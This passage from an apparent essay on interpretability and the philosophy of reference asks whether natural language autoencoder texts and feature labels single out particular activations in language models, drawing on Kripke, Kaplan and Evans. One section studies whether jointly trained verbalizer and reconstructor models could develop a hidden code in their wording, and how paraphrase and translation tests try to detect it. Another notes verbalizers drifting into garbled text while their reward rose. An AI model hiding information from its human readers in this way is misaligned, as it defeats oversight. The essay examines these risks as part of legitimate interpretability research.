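Researchers have since changed what they label and how they score the labels. Feldhus and Kopf describe a shift from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Some methods now give one feature several labels. Some scoring methods replace the graded prediction for each token with a yes-or-no prediction of whether a passage activates the feature. Others activate the feature artificially and test whether the model's output changes in the way the label implies.

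*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that, once trained, labels features without example passages. The method adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal vectors as the model processes a fixed prompt, and trains the later layers to write the feature's label. The training labels still come from the older procedure. A judging model rated the new label as agreeing with the old one for 52.3% of 1,000 features not seen in training. Agreement was 56.1% on another 1,000 whose old labels met a stricter standard, and 80.5% on 200 from the start of the feature list that met the same standard. Without the training, agreement was below 3% on all three sets. Meng and colleagues note that the old labels may themselves be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that a new label is correct.

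Like an NLA's verbalizer, this system takes a single vector and produces words, but those words can be very general. When Meng and colleagues reversed the directions of two nearly perpendicular features (a cosine of 0.09), the system wrote "lesson plan" for both. It wrote "dates and years" for both features in another such pair. These are selected examples, and the system was trained on short labels, so an NLA's longer paragraphs may be more specific. Still, the examples show that a description produced from one vector can also fit others.

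### Does a neuron fire on all and only what its label names?

A label meant to describe a class can still describe the wrong one. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this on the labels from Bills and colleagues in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They interpreted a label as a claim that the neuron fires (has a value above zero) on *all* the inputs that the label names and *only* on those. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so the test covered only the highest-scoring labels.

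To test "all", they had a language model list twenty words or phrases covered by each label and put each one into a sentence. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron fired, and asked the language model whether the label covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their labels described, and the labels covered 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, a higher score from the original procedure did not mean a better result here (the correlation was −0.1).

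Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001". Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random, so the mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, and the label will almost always get a perfect score.

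They also tested whether the labelled neurons matter to the model's behaviour. They took a neuron's value from one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another. In their example, a value from "The year after 2000 is" goes into "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. The tasks included converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, changing neurons selected by their labels had about as much effect as changing neurons chosen at random. In the terms used earlier, the labels are rather poor characterisations of neurons and even poorer explanations.

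### One label, many features

Even an accurate label may fail to identify the feature it belongs to. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. Of these features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 features across different layers of two models were labelled "plural nouns". Identifying one feature among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels supplied about 6.65 bits on average, leaving as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

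McCann's totals for the two models, 470 and 277, don't add up to 722, even allowing for the one duplicate he mentions, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. He studied only labels written by people. He expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but has not tested this.

Labels like these are general in two ways. "Plural nouns" describes many activations, as its author intended, but it also doesn't identify which of 101 features is responding. The usual scoring can't detect the second problem because it compares the label with only one feature's responses. McCann proposes a score that uses pairs of passages, one that activates the feature but not a similar feature, and one that does the reverse. A judge then uses the label to decide which passage activates the feature. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the judge will be right only half the time.

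So labels are general partly by choice, and they could become more specific if researchers rewarded specificity. The same may be true of texts about single activations, which their developers currently advise people to read for themes.

### Where a class has no sharp edge

So far, "verse" has stood for a definite set of activations, but the word is vague. Song lyrics, rhyming slogans and prose set out in short lines are borderline cases, so the word's extension has no exact boundary. If one activation in 128 comes from verse on a strict reading and one in 64 on a generous reading, the word provides either 7 bits or 6, and its meaning doesn't determine which.

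A difference of one bit per claim adds up over a long description. Suppose a description makes twenty independent claims, each true of one state in eight on a strict reading and one in four on a generous reading. In a pool of a trillion activations, we would expect about 0.000001 other matches on the strict reading and about 0.9 on the generous one. The same text might then fit one state or two, depending on how we treat borderline cases.

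Feature labels have this problem too. More than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. The punctuation label is ambiguous, but either reading would give a fairly definite class. "Related to" is vague, because things can be more or less related to pizza, whereas a neuron's value is either above zero or not. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English for such explanations.

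Vagueness doesn't explain the error rates in their test, though, because they removed ambiguous sentences beforehand and "Thursday" is clearly a day of the week.

Vagueness also doesn't prevent a description from fitting only one thing. "The tall man" has a clear referent in a room with one very tall man and several short ones, even though "tall" has no exact boundary. Vague words make the referent unclear only when the contrast set contains borderline cases. In the earlier pool of one couplet and thirty-nine conversations about tax, "verse" picks out the couplet on any reading.

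Vagueness is in some ways a bigger problem for the sceptic, who says that a description refers to a class. "Verse" could refer to a class that includes song lyrics, one that excludes them, or any of countless others that differ only in borderline cases. If words are too vague to single out one activation, they also seem too vague to single out one of these classes. The sceptic would do better to say that a description is true of some states and false of others, with a few undecided, and doesn't refer to any state or class.

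## The view that a state is singled out by pointing, address or causal origin

According to reference by link, a description of activations can be about one state because of how the two are connected, even if its words fit many states, as the sceptic says, or none. Similarly, a label that reads "fragile" is about the crate it is attached to, although millions of other crates are fragile too. It would still be about that crate if the crate were full of bricks and the label were false.

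### Names whose descriptions don't fit

The best-known arguments for this kind of view are about people's names. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions its user has in mind. He also argued against Searle's version, which requires only that most of the descriptions fit.

In some of Kripke's examples, the speaker's description fits more than one person. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be able to say only that he is "a physicist or something". That description also fits the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, yet the speaker can still use "Feynman" to refer to Feynman.

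In other cases, the description fits the wrong person. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that an obscure man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If fit determined reference, everyone who said "Gödel" would have been talking about Schmidt, and Kripke thinks they clearly would not have been. He adds a case that he believed to be real. People know Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of certain axioms about numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them. These people have a false belief about Peano rather than a true belief about Dedekind.

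*The Links of Causal Chains* (Kamp, 2022) summarises Kripke's alternative, in which a name refers because of how it originated and spread. On this view, someone introduces the name in a kind of baptism, and the people present pass it on to others. Each new user must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, but they needn't remember who that was, or even be right about it. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the chain through which he actually got the name.

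Kripke's Gödel case carries over to activations. The verbalizer's text for the couplet wrongly gives "rabbit" as the last word before the newline. Suppose the pool of activations also contains one from a second poem about a carrot thief, in which a line does end in "rabbit". Everything in the text might be true of that activation. If fit determines reference, the text then refers to the second poem's activation, even though that activation had no influence on the text. It seems more natural to say that the text is about the couplet's activation and gets something wrong.

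Fit can still determine reference in some uses. Kripke accepts that a speaker could decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, and would then refer to Schmidt. Similarly, a researcher might enter an NLA text into a search tool to find whichever activation matches it best. The text's origin is then irrelevant. But most people read NLA texts as reports on the activation that went into the verbalizer, and for that use the example counts against the view that fit determines reference.

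### Pointing at a thing

"This" and "that" can refer to something nobody has mentioned before, whereas a name needs a history of use. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, argued that such a word refers to whatever an accompanying *demonstration* picks out. The demonstration usually involves pointing at something in view, but "Stop that man" works without a gesture if only one man is rushing towards the door.

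Without a demonstration, "that" is *incomplete*, because the rules of the language don't settle what it refers to. Kaplan distinguishes this from a *vacuous* demonstrative, whose demonstration fails. The speaker may be hallucinating, or may be pointing at the wrong kind of thing, such as a flower he calls "he" because he thinks it is a man in disguise. There may also be too many candidates, as when someone points at two intertwined vines and says "that vine".

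Kaplan also held that demonstratives are directly referential, meaning that what the speaker says concerns the object itself and not a description of it. Suppose someone points at Paul and says where he lives. According to Kaplan, whether the claim would have been true in other circumstances depends only on where Paul would have lived, even if he had looked different or no one had pointed at him. Paul's appearance may help a listener identify him without being part of the claim.

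### "Here is the vector"

In Kaplan's terms, the words "Here is the vector:" in the verbalizer's prompt are the demonstrative, and the activation inserted after them provides the demonstration. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print the whole prompt, which contains an instruction to describe "the semantic content of that activation vector". The model turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, and the program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer receives no other information about its target, such as the surrounding text.

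For the researcher who runs the program, this works much as Kaplan describes, and it can fail in the ways he lists. If a bug left the placeholder's ordinary embedding in position, a researcher who said "the vector" would be pointing at the wrong kind of thing, as in Kaplan's flower example. If the program inserted the average of two activations, the resulting list of numbers would not come from any single activation.

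The comparison has a complication, because what stands in the prompt is a rescaled copy. Kaplan mentions a speaker who points at a city on a map and says "In two weeks, I will be here", meaning the city and not the paper. A researcher who inserts a copy can similarly mean the activation it came from. This gives reference by link an advantage with duplicates such as Monday's and Tuesday's activations. If the program made the copy from Monday's, the text can be about Monday's, even though neither the text nor the vector gives any sign of it. (If the program had merged the two into one stored entry, the history would no longer favour either.)

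The verbalizer's answer also has no demonstrative, but it may not need one. Suppose a mechanic is asked to describe the vehicle outside and writes "red, four doors, dented". His answer has no grammatical subject, but it is clearly about that vehicle, because that is what he was asked to describe. We can read an NLA text the same way, as a list of claims about the vector in the prompt, so we don't need to add a "the" and treat the list as a definite description.

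This reading also helps explain how researchers use several texts at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could alter what Claude Opus 4.6 took its reward to be, using the activation at the end of one tag in its instructions. They had the verbalizer write five texts for that activation, edited each one, and averaged the resulting changes. The texts could differ in wording and detail because the verbalizer picks each word partly by chance. If each text referred to whatever state fit its description, the five might single out five different states, or none. If they are instead answers to the same question about one activation, they all concern that activation.

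The truth of some claims in NLA texts even depends on the link. In the couplet's text, "final token" means the last token the model had read when it computed the activation. The same phrase would refer to a different token if the text were applied to an activation one position earlier. Kaplan makes a similar point about "now" in a recorded telephone message, where listeners have to know whether it means the time of recording or the time of playback.

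### Who can use the demonstrative

If a model's words can refer to anything at all, which is a separate question, the verbalizer seems to have what it needs to refer to the vector in its prompt. The vector affects the text, and its position distinguishes it from the rest of the prompt. But the vector is a copy, and nothing in the prompt connects it to a particular run, layer or token. The verbalizer is rather like someone describing a photograph without knowing where or when it was taken. Only the researcher can connect the copy to Monday's newline.

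A human who reads only the text is worse off, because nothing in front of her indicates which activation it describes. The activation does exist, so in Kaplan's terms her "that state" is incomplete, not vacuous. The online version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper lets readers click on a highlighted token in a transcript to see the text for it. By clicking, the reader points at the token on the screen to refer to the activation that the model computed at that token, as with the map.

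If Kripke is right, the reader might be able to refer to the state without clicking. Suppose a colleague sends her the text and she replies that the state seems to involve a rabbit. She intends to talk about whichever state he was talking about, and he got the text from a program that read one particular activation. That chain might be enough for her reply to refer to that activation.

### What an address fixes

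An address can supply the missing link more explicitly. With Denamganaï's choice of layer and token, for example, the address would be "the layer-21 activation at the second-last token when these weights processed this prompt".

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Together with the prompt, they determine a vector for every layer and position. Adding a layer number and a position gives an address that locates exactly one vector value, rounding aside, because each step of the computation has only one result. If the run produces 16,000 vectors, selecting one takes about 14 bits.

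The address relies on conventions. Some programs number the layers from 0 and others from 1. "The layer-21 activation" could be the vector that enters the layer or the one that leaves it. Which token is second-to-last depends on whether we count the markers that a chat program adds at the end of a message. Two laboratories with different conventions could use the same words for different vectors.

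Computers also keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine rounds every result to three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two 0.4s and then adds 100, it gets 101. Real machines keep more digits but still round, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and often the number of prompts processed together. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when a model is close to switching from one output to another. In one toy experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such numerical details could affect whether Opus 4.6 answered with an odd or an even number.

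| Detail in the address | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| weights, exact tokens, layer, position | the vector value, apart from rounding |
| number format, software, hardware, how many prompts run together | the vector value to the last digit |
| time or log entry of the run, and which copy of the model ran | one occurrence |

The third row is necessary even if the first two are complete, as Monday's and Tuesday's identical runs showed.

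An address doesn't describe the state it locates, however detailed the address is. In the toy model from earlier, "the vector that leaves this layer at this position" locates (0.5, −0.5, 0.3, 0.5), but nobody could work out from those words that the third number is 0.3. A reader who sees that the prompt is a couplet may guess that the activation has to do with verse, but she would be relying on what she knows about trained models. If the weights were random, an address of the same form would locate a vector just as precisely, and she would have no reason to think that the vector represented a rhyme or a rabbit.

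### Whether an address is itself a description

The address begins with "the", and exactly one vector value satisfies it. A defender of reference by fit can therefore claim it as a successful definite description, and Russell's analysis applies to it.

The claim is strongest for vector values. "These weights" and "this prompt" are demonstratives, but we could replace them by writing out every weight and token. For a model like Denamganaï's, the resulting description would contain billions of numbers, but it would still be purely general. It would fit only one vector, however often the model produced it, and would need no causal connection to a particular run.

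General detail alone can't single out an occurrence, however. As with Strawson's duplicates, separating Monday's run from Tuesday's requires an anchor, such as a date or a log entry, that links the description to one of them.

A defender of fit might reply that links can be described too. Kripke reports a general version of this argument from Robert Nozick. If someone had a complete theory of what makes a thing the referent of a name, only the referent would meet the theory's conditions. The description "the thing that meets these conditions" would then fit only the referent, and the description theory would be trivially true. Kripke answered that he had no such theory, and that such a description would be completely different from those Russell or Searle had in mind.

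For NLA texts, the description would be something like "the activation from which the program made the copy that led to this text". That fits one activation, but it isn't in the text. It is a description of the text's history, and it would fit just as well if the text consisted entirely of mistakes. So the defender can keep the theory that reference is always by fit only by giving up the claim that the verbalizer's paragraph provides the fit. (A reader also can't fall back on "the state to which this text refers". Kripke compares such moves to deciding to use "Glunk" for the man one calls "Glunk".)

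Kripke also allows descriptions to introduce names. His example is Neptune, which Urbain Leverrier may have named before anyone had seen it, describing it as the cause of certain disturbances in the orbits of other planets. The description fixed what "Neptune" referred to, but it didn't become the name's meaning. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, the planet would not have caused those disturbances, but it would still have been Neptune. Soames describes this as the distinction between descriptions that give a name's meaning and descriptions that only fix its reference. Gareth Evans invented a purer case, which Chrisley discusses in *Singular Terms and Reference*. Evans proposed to call whoever invented the zip "Julius", and he placed names like this between ordinary names and definite descriptions.

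A laboratory could introduce the name "Bertha" in the same way, by giving the full address of Monday's newline activation. If the prompt had ended differently, another vector would have been at that layer and position, but that vector wouldn't have been Bertha. So an address can serve as a description when the name is introduced, and afterwards only explain how the name got its referent.

### Which link in the chain

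Many things besides the activation contributed to the couplet's text. Someone typed the prompt, training data shaped the model's weights, and earlier layers computed vectors that fed into the newline's vector. The program then copied that vector, and the verbalizer computed many more before it wrote a word. If a text is about whatever caused it, we need a reason to say that this text is about the activation and not about one of its other causes.

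Kripke recognized that a causal chain linking a name to something isn't enough to make the name refer to it. Our use of "Santa Claus" may trace back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't talking about him. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, the aardvark's name is causally connected to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. Kripke excludes the aardvark case by requiring that speakers intend to keep the same reference. He said he was offering a better picture of naming, not a full theory.

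Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang, 2017) objects that this gives strange results when the information comes from the wrong source. Applied to NLA texts, the proposal seems to make the difficulty worse, because the information about a carrot came from the couplet and the activation only passed it on. By this standard the text might well be about the couplet, a view that also has separate arguments for it.

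Causation alone can't settle which state a description refers to. Suppose we keep the activation fixed and change the prompt that led to it. The verbalizer receives the same input as before, so the prompt can influence the text only through the activation. This seems to be a reason to choose the activation over the prompt. But by the same test we would choose the copy over the activation, since changing the original after the program has copied it makes no difference either, and we would choose the verbalizer's own later vectors over the copy. The test always selects the last link that we are willing to consider.

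A better reply uses the demonstration. The prompt is about a *vector from a language model*, which excludes the training data and whoever typed the couplet. It presents the vector in a particular place, which excludes the vectors at earlier layers and those that the verbalizer computes later. This leaves the original activation and its rescaled copy. If we count states by vector value after scaling, these are the same state. If we want an occurrence, the researcher's purpose determines which one is meant, just as a person's purpose determines what they mean when they point at a map.

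The verbalizer's training gives this reply some independent support. Training rewarded reconstruction, so it favoured texts that carry information about the target vector. It did not reward information about the copy's storage or about which run produced it. But the history is mixed, because the verbalizer's initial training used summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was asked to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where a passage ends, but it saw only the text, not the activation.

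Suppose the program reads the wrong position, so the researcher believes she inserted the newline's activation when she inserted the comma's. The text is still a response to the comma's activation, just as the man who misremembers his source still refers to the orator. But her own remark that "the newline activation represents a rabbit" refers to the newline's activation, because it contains an address that picks out the newline.

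Later use of a name can correct such a mistake. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, stresses that people usually encounter a name's bearer many times after first naming it, and that each encounter can connect the name to it again. If someone stored the comma's vector under "Bertha" by accident, but the laboratory then spent a year studying the newline's vector under that name, "Bertha" could come to refer to the newline's vector. A single NLA text has no such history, because the verbalizer wrote it in response to one insertion.

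### A reader who cannot tell which state it is

Evans raised a different difficulty in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), where he held that we can think about a particular object only if we know which object it is. He called this requirement Russell's Principle. Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that this means being able to distinguish the object from everything else. We might do so by perceiving it, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing facts that set it apart.

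Evans gives the example of a blindfolded person who, with several people nearby, points in some direction and says "That person is F". The words may refer to whoever stands in that direction, but Evans suggests that the speaker might not be thinking of anyone in particular.

A reader who finds an NLA text in a printer is in much the same position. She can say "this state represents a plan to rhyme", and a causal chain connects the text to one activation, but she couldn't tell that activation from many others. If Evans is right, her words might refer to it while she fails to think about it. The objection matters because we describe activations in English so that people can think about them.

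She can't perceive an activation as she would a person in the room, and McDowell (1998), in *Evans, Gareth (1946–80)*, notes that demonstrative thinking for Evans exploits an object's "perceptible presence". But she could do better if she had the vector in a file, because she could subtract it from any other vector and check whether the result is zero. This would let her reliably recognise the vector's value, but not a particular occurrence of it.

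Someone who has an activation's address knows a fact that sets it apart. Evans's model of a basic identification is very similar to an address. On his account, a statue differs from everything else by being a statue at a certain place and time, and an activation is likewise the only one at a certain layer and position in a certain run. Evans did not discuss such cases, and it is unclear whether he would have accepted this one. Sainsbury points out a tension in Evans's view, since Evans denied that a name like "Julius" meets the requirement even though his basic identifications are themselves descriptions in form.

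We might also reject Evans's requirement. Sainsbury argues that anyone who can refer to a thing can think about it. A student who hears a lecturer say that David Hume was an eighteenth-century philosopher can at once use the name to refer to Hume, and if she does so intentionally, she must have him in mind in some way. In an example from Evans, a man overhears people in a pub discussing someone called Louis and asks what Louis did next. Evans came to doubt that the man denotes one French king more than another. Sainsbury replies that the man means whoever the others mean, and that he can do so without knowing that Louis was a king. By this argument, the reader at the printer can think about the activation as well as refer to it. Tyler Burge, quoted in Grush's *Understanding Evans*, also called Evans's requirements "hardly self-evident".

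*Discriminatory Capacities, Russell's Principle, and the Importance of Losing Sight of Objects* (2016) defends Evans but argues that he did not introduce the principle to explain what fixes reference. If that is correct, the objection does not rule out reference by link. The chain could determine which activation the text is about, while the principle concerns what a reader needs in order to think about that activation.

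Strawson placed a similar requirement on the listener. De Lima's *Identifying Knowledge and Communication* presents it as the principle that a hearer needs identifying knowledge to understand what a speaker is saying. A reader who lacks an address may not meet that condition even if Sainsbury is right about thought. With only the paragraph, she also can't test its claims about the state, because she doesn't know where to make a change. If she had the address and access to the model, she could compute the activation again, change it, and see whether the rhyme changes.

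## How much of one activation survives being put into words

Unlike an address, which gives only an activation's location, an NLA text describes the activation without specifying which run or layer it came from. To single out that activation by fit, the text has to preserve enough information about it to distinguish it from others.

How much of an activation a description captures is hard to check directly, because nobody has an independent list of what the activation contains. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language introduction to the method, gives this as the reason for training a second model to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. If the second model succeeds, the text must contain a good deal of information about the activation in some form.

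### From a vector to a text and back

An NLA uses three copies of one language model. The *target model* never changes, and researchers take activations from one of its layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through for most of their measurements on Claude models. The other two copies become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's text inside a fixed prompt that begins "Summary of the following text". Šekrst and Geld point out that its activation at the end of this prompt is the state of a model that has just read a description, not yet the activation we want. A last step, also learned, multiplies this vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector to estimate the original.

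Training tries to minimise the loss

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is a text that the verbalizer wrote for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one text leads to the estimate (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If another leads to (0, 1), the error is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the first text is better.

Neither copy can do its task at first. An ordinary language model has not been trained on middle-layer activations in place of words, and it outputs nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, the initial training on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the text's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

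The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the summaries. The verbalizer writes several texts about an activation, and the reconstructor turns each text into a vector. Texts that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts like them. At the same time, training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring its vectors closer to the original activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the method on the model Qwen3-8B, comparing eight texts for each activation over 500 rounds.

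A text can earn a high reward without being true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by combining the warm start with a *KL penalty*. Such a penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the verbalizer as it was at the start of reinforcement learning.

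They report the results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / L_mean,

where L_mean is the loss from always guessing the average activation. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen specialised processors.

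### What a score of 0.7 means as an angle

FVE measures improvement over guessing the average activation, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the activation is in the text. An angle is easier to interpret because the scaled activations all have length one and differ only in direction.

To find the angle, we need to know how similar activations are to begin with. Suppose that two activations chosen at random have an average cosine of 0.5. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so 0.5 corresponds to 60°.) This value is an assumption, and what follows is arithmetic, not a measurement by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues:

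1. The average activation has a squared length of 0.5, so guessing it every time gives a mean squared error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
2. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of that error, which is 0.15.
3. If we also scale the reconstruction to length one, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the reconstruction and the original. So cos θ is 0.925 and θ is about 22°.

The same calculation gives the following angles for other scores.

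| FVE | Squared error | Angle from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (after the warm start) | 0.325 | 33° |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 26° |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 22° |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 18° |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 4° |

An FVE of 0.7 would correspond to an angle of 14° if the average cosine were 0.8 instead of 0.5, and to 32° if it were 0.

If we knew nothing about the input, we could guess the average activation, which on the same assumptions is about 45° from a typical one. The text roughly halves that error, to 22°. Two unrelated activations are about 60° apart, so most should lie well outside the 22° region around a reconstruction. Denamganaï reports a consistent result from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This takes about ten bits of information, whereas identifying one among a trillion would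 take about forty.

The region within 22° of a reconstruction still includes many possible activations. If two activations each lie 22° from the same reconstruction, in unrelated directions, they are about 31° from each other, with a cosine of 0.86, and the text fits both equally well. Activations at neighbouring tokens of one passage may well be that close. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ of all possible directions lie within 22° of a given one, but that region is more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as large as the region within one degree. Real activations occupy only a small part of this space, so the number of real activations that the text could equally describe depends on the contrast set.

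FVE also doesn't show which part of an activation is missing. Suppose the plan to rhyme with "rabbit" accounts for 1% of the variance. A reconstructor could lose it completely and still score 0.99, while an NLA with a lower score might preserve it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts from three NLAs contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two for smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The researchers caution that the comparison is hard to interpret because the models themselves differ. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a reconstruction close in angle to the original activation is close in every respect that matters.

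### Differences that the texts leave out

Scaling removes an activation's length before the verbalizer receives it, so activations that differ only in length become identical. Gemma-3-27B, for example, occasionally produces activations much longer than the rest, and scaling erases that difference. Length can also affect the model's later computation, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns it by 45°, but adding (0, 1) to (10, 0) turns it by only about 6°.

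One activation can lead to many texts, so two different texts don't necessarily come from different activations. Two similar texts don't show that the activations were the same, either. An NLA text therefore doesn't reliably identify one activation the way a catalogue number identifies one item.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October 2026 study of four open models, measures how far a small amount of extra training moves a model's activations. On ordinary prompts, the median shift was 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.18 for Llama-3.3-70B. These are squared distances, measured relative to the typical squared spread of activations across ordinary prompts. On the same scale, an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 has an error of about 0.3, which is larger than either shift.

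So an NLA's reconstruction error can be larger than the distance between the original model's activation and the retrained model's. The reconstruction might still be closer to the correct activation, since the error can be in any direction, but the score doesn't guarantee this. An FVE of 0.7 may therefore be too low to tell which of two closely related models produced a state.

### Could the text contain a hidden code?

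So far we have assumed that the reconstructor uses what the words mean. But two models trained together could develop a private code that carries information in the order of the paragraphs or the choice between synonyms. Reference by fit would then fail even if the reconstruction were perfect, because a human reader goes by the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by changing the texts and measuring how much the FVE fell. They paraphrased the texts, translated them into French, and shuffled the order of their points. Each change keeps the meaning but should disrupt a code that depends on wording or order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. This is good evidence against the simplest kinds of code.

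Two other changes lowered the score substantially: compressing the text to two or three sentences, and rewriting it to be coherent, which included removing claims that contradicted each other. These drops may also have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, because both changes remove content. That reasoning seems right for the compressed version.

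The coherence result is harder to reconcile with reference by fit. No activation satisfies two contradictory claims, so a text that contains them fits nothing. Yet the rewriting that removed such claims made reconstruction worse. A plausible explanation is that the reconstructor combines information from the claims without requiring the activation to satisfy them all. Similarly, if a witness says a car was red and later says it was orange, we learn something about its colour even though both statements can't be true.

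The tests also can't detect a code made of ordinary sentences. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French keeps its false claims along with its true ones, so the reconstructor could still use a false claim that regularly accompanied a certain type of activation. This is realistic, since Denamganaï reports that an NLA trained from a deliberately implausible starting point reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard one.

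Another approach is to keep the text fixed and change the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score of the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer to that of an independent one. If the text depended on a private convention between the verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it, the independent reconstructor should score much worse.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe an informal experiment in which they gave a reconstructor ordinary feature labels instead of a verbalizer's text and compared the resulting vectors with the features' directions. The match was "almost always very bad". This might mean that reconstructors work only on the style of text they were trained on, but the evidence is weak because Lin and Chanin suspect a mistake in their approach, and because a feature's direction is a different sort of vector from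 a whole activation.

### Changing the text to change the model

Reconstruction shows that a text contains information about an activation, but not that the target model uses that information. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some texts and used the results to alter the model's computation.

In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment on the carrot couplet, they also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one vector from the other. They then added the difference, Δ, to the real activation at the newline:

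h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

The strength α is the length of the added vector relative to the activation, so at 0.5 the vector is half as long as the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

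Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the entire activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, scaled to the original activation's length. This didn't change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse".

Adding Δ leaves the original activation in place, including everything missing from the text, while replacement keeps only the activation's length. That length has to come from outside the text because an NLA doesn't record it.

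The formula for adding Δ also discards the natural size of the edit. Suppose the original and edited texts give reconstructions 10° apart. Their difference then has a length of about 0.17, so adding it at a strength of 0.5 pushes the activation almost three times as far as the edit alone would. This may partly explain why addition worked on Opus 4.6 when replacement didn't. Another possibility is that Opus 4.6 can still get the rhyme from other positions or layers, in which case even a perfect replacement at the newline would have no effect.

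### Control over a direction or a grasp of one state

Editing the verbalizer's text changes what the model does, but this doesn't show that the text is about this particular activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes whatever they have in common. Both texts describe playful verse, a joke and a newline, so most of this should cancel out. The remaining vector represents something like "a mouse and not a rabbit", and many other states could share that direction.

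Turning up a thermostat warms a particular room, but the instruction "two degrees warmer" doesn't identify the room. Similarly, the edited text provided only the change to make. The researchers identified the state to change when they chose the newline of this prompt.

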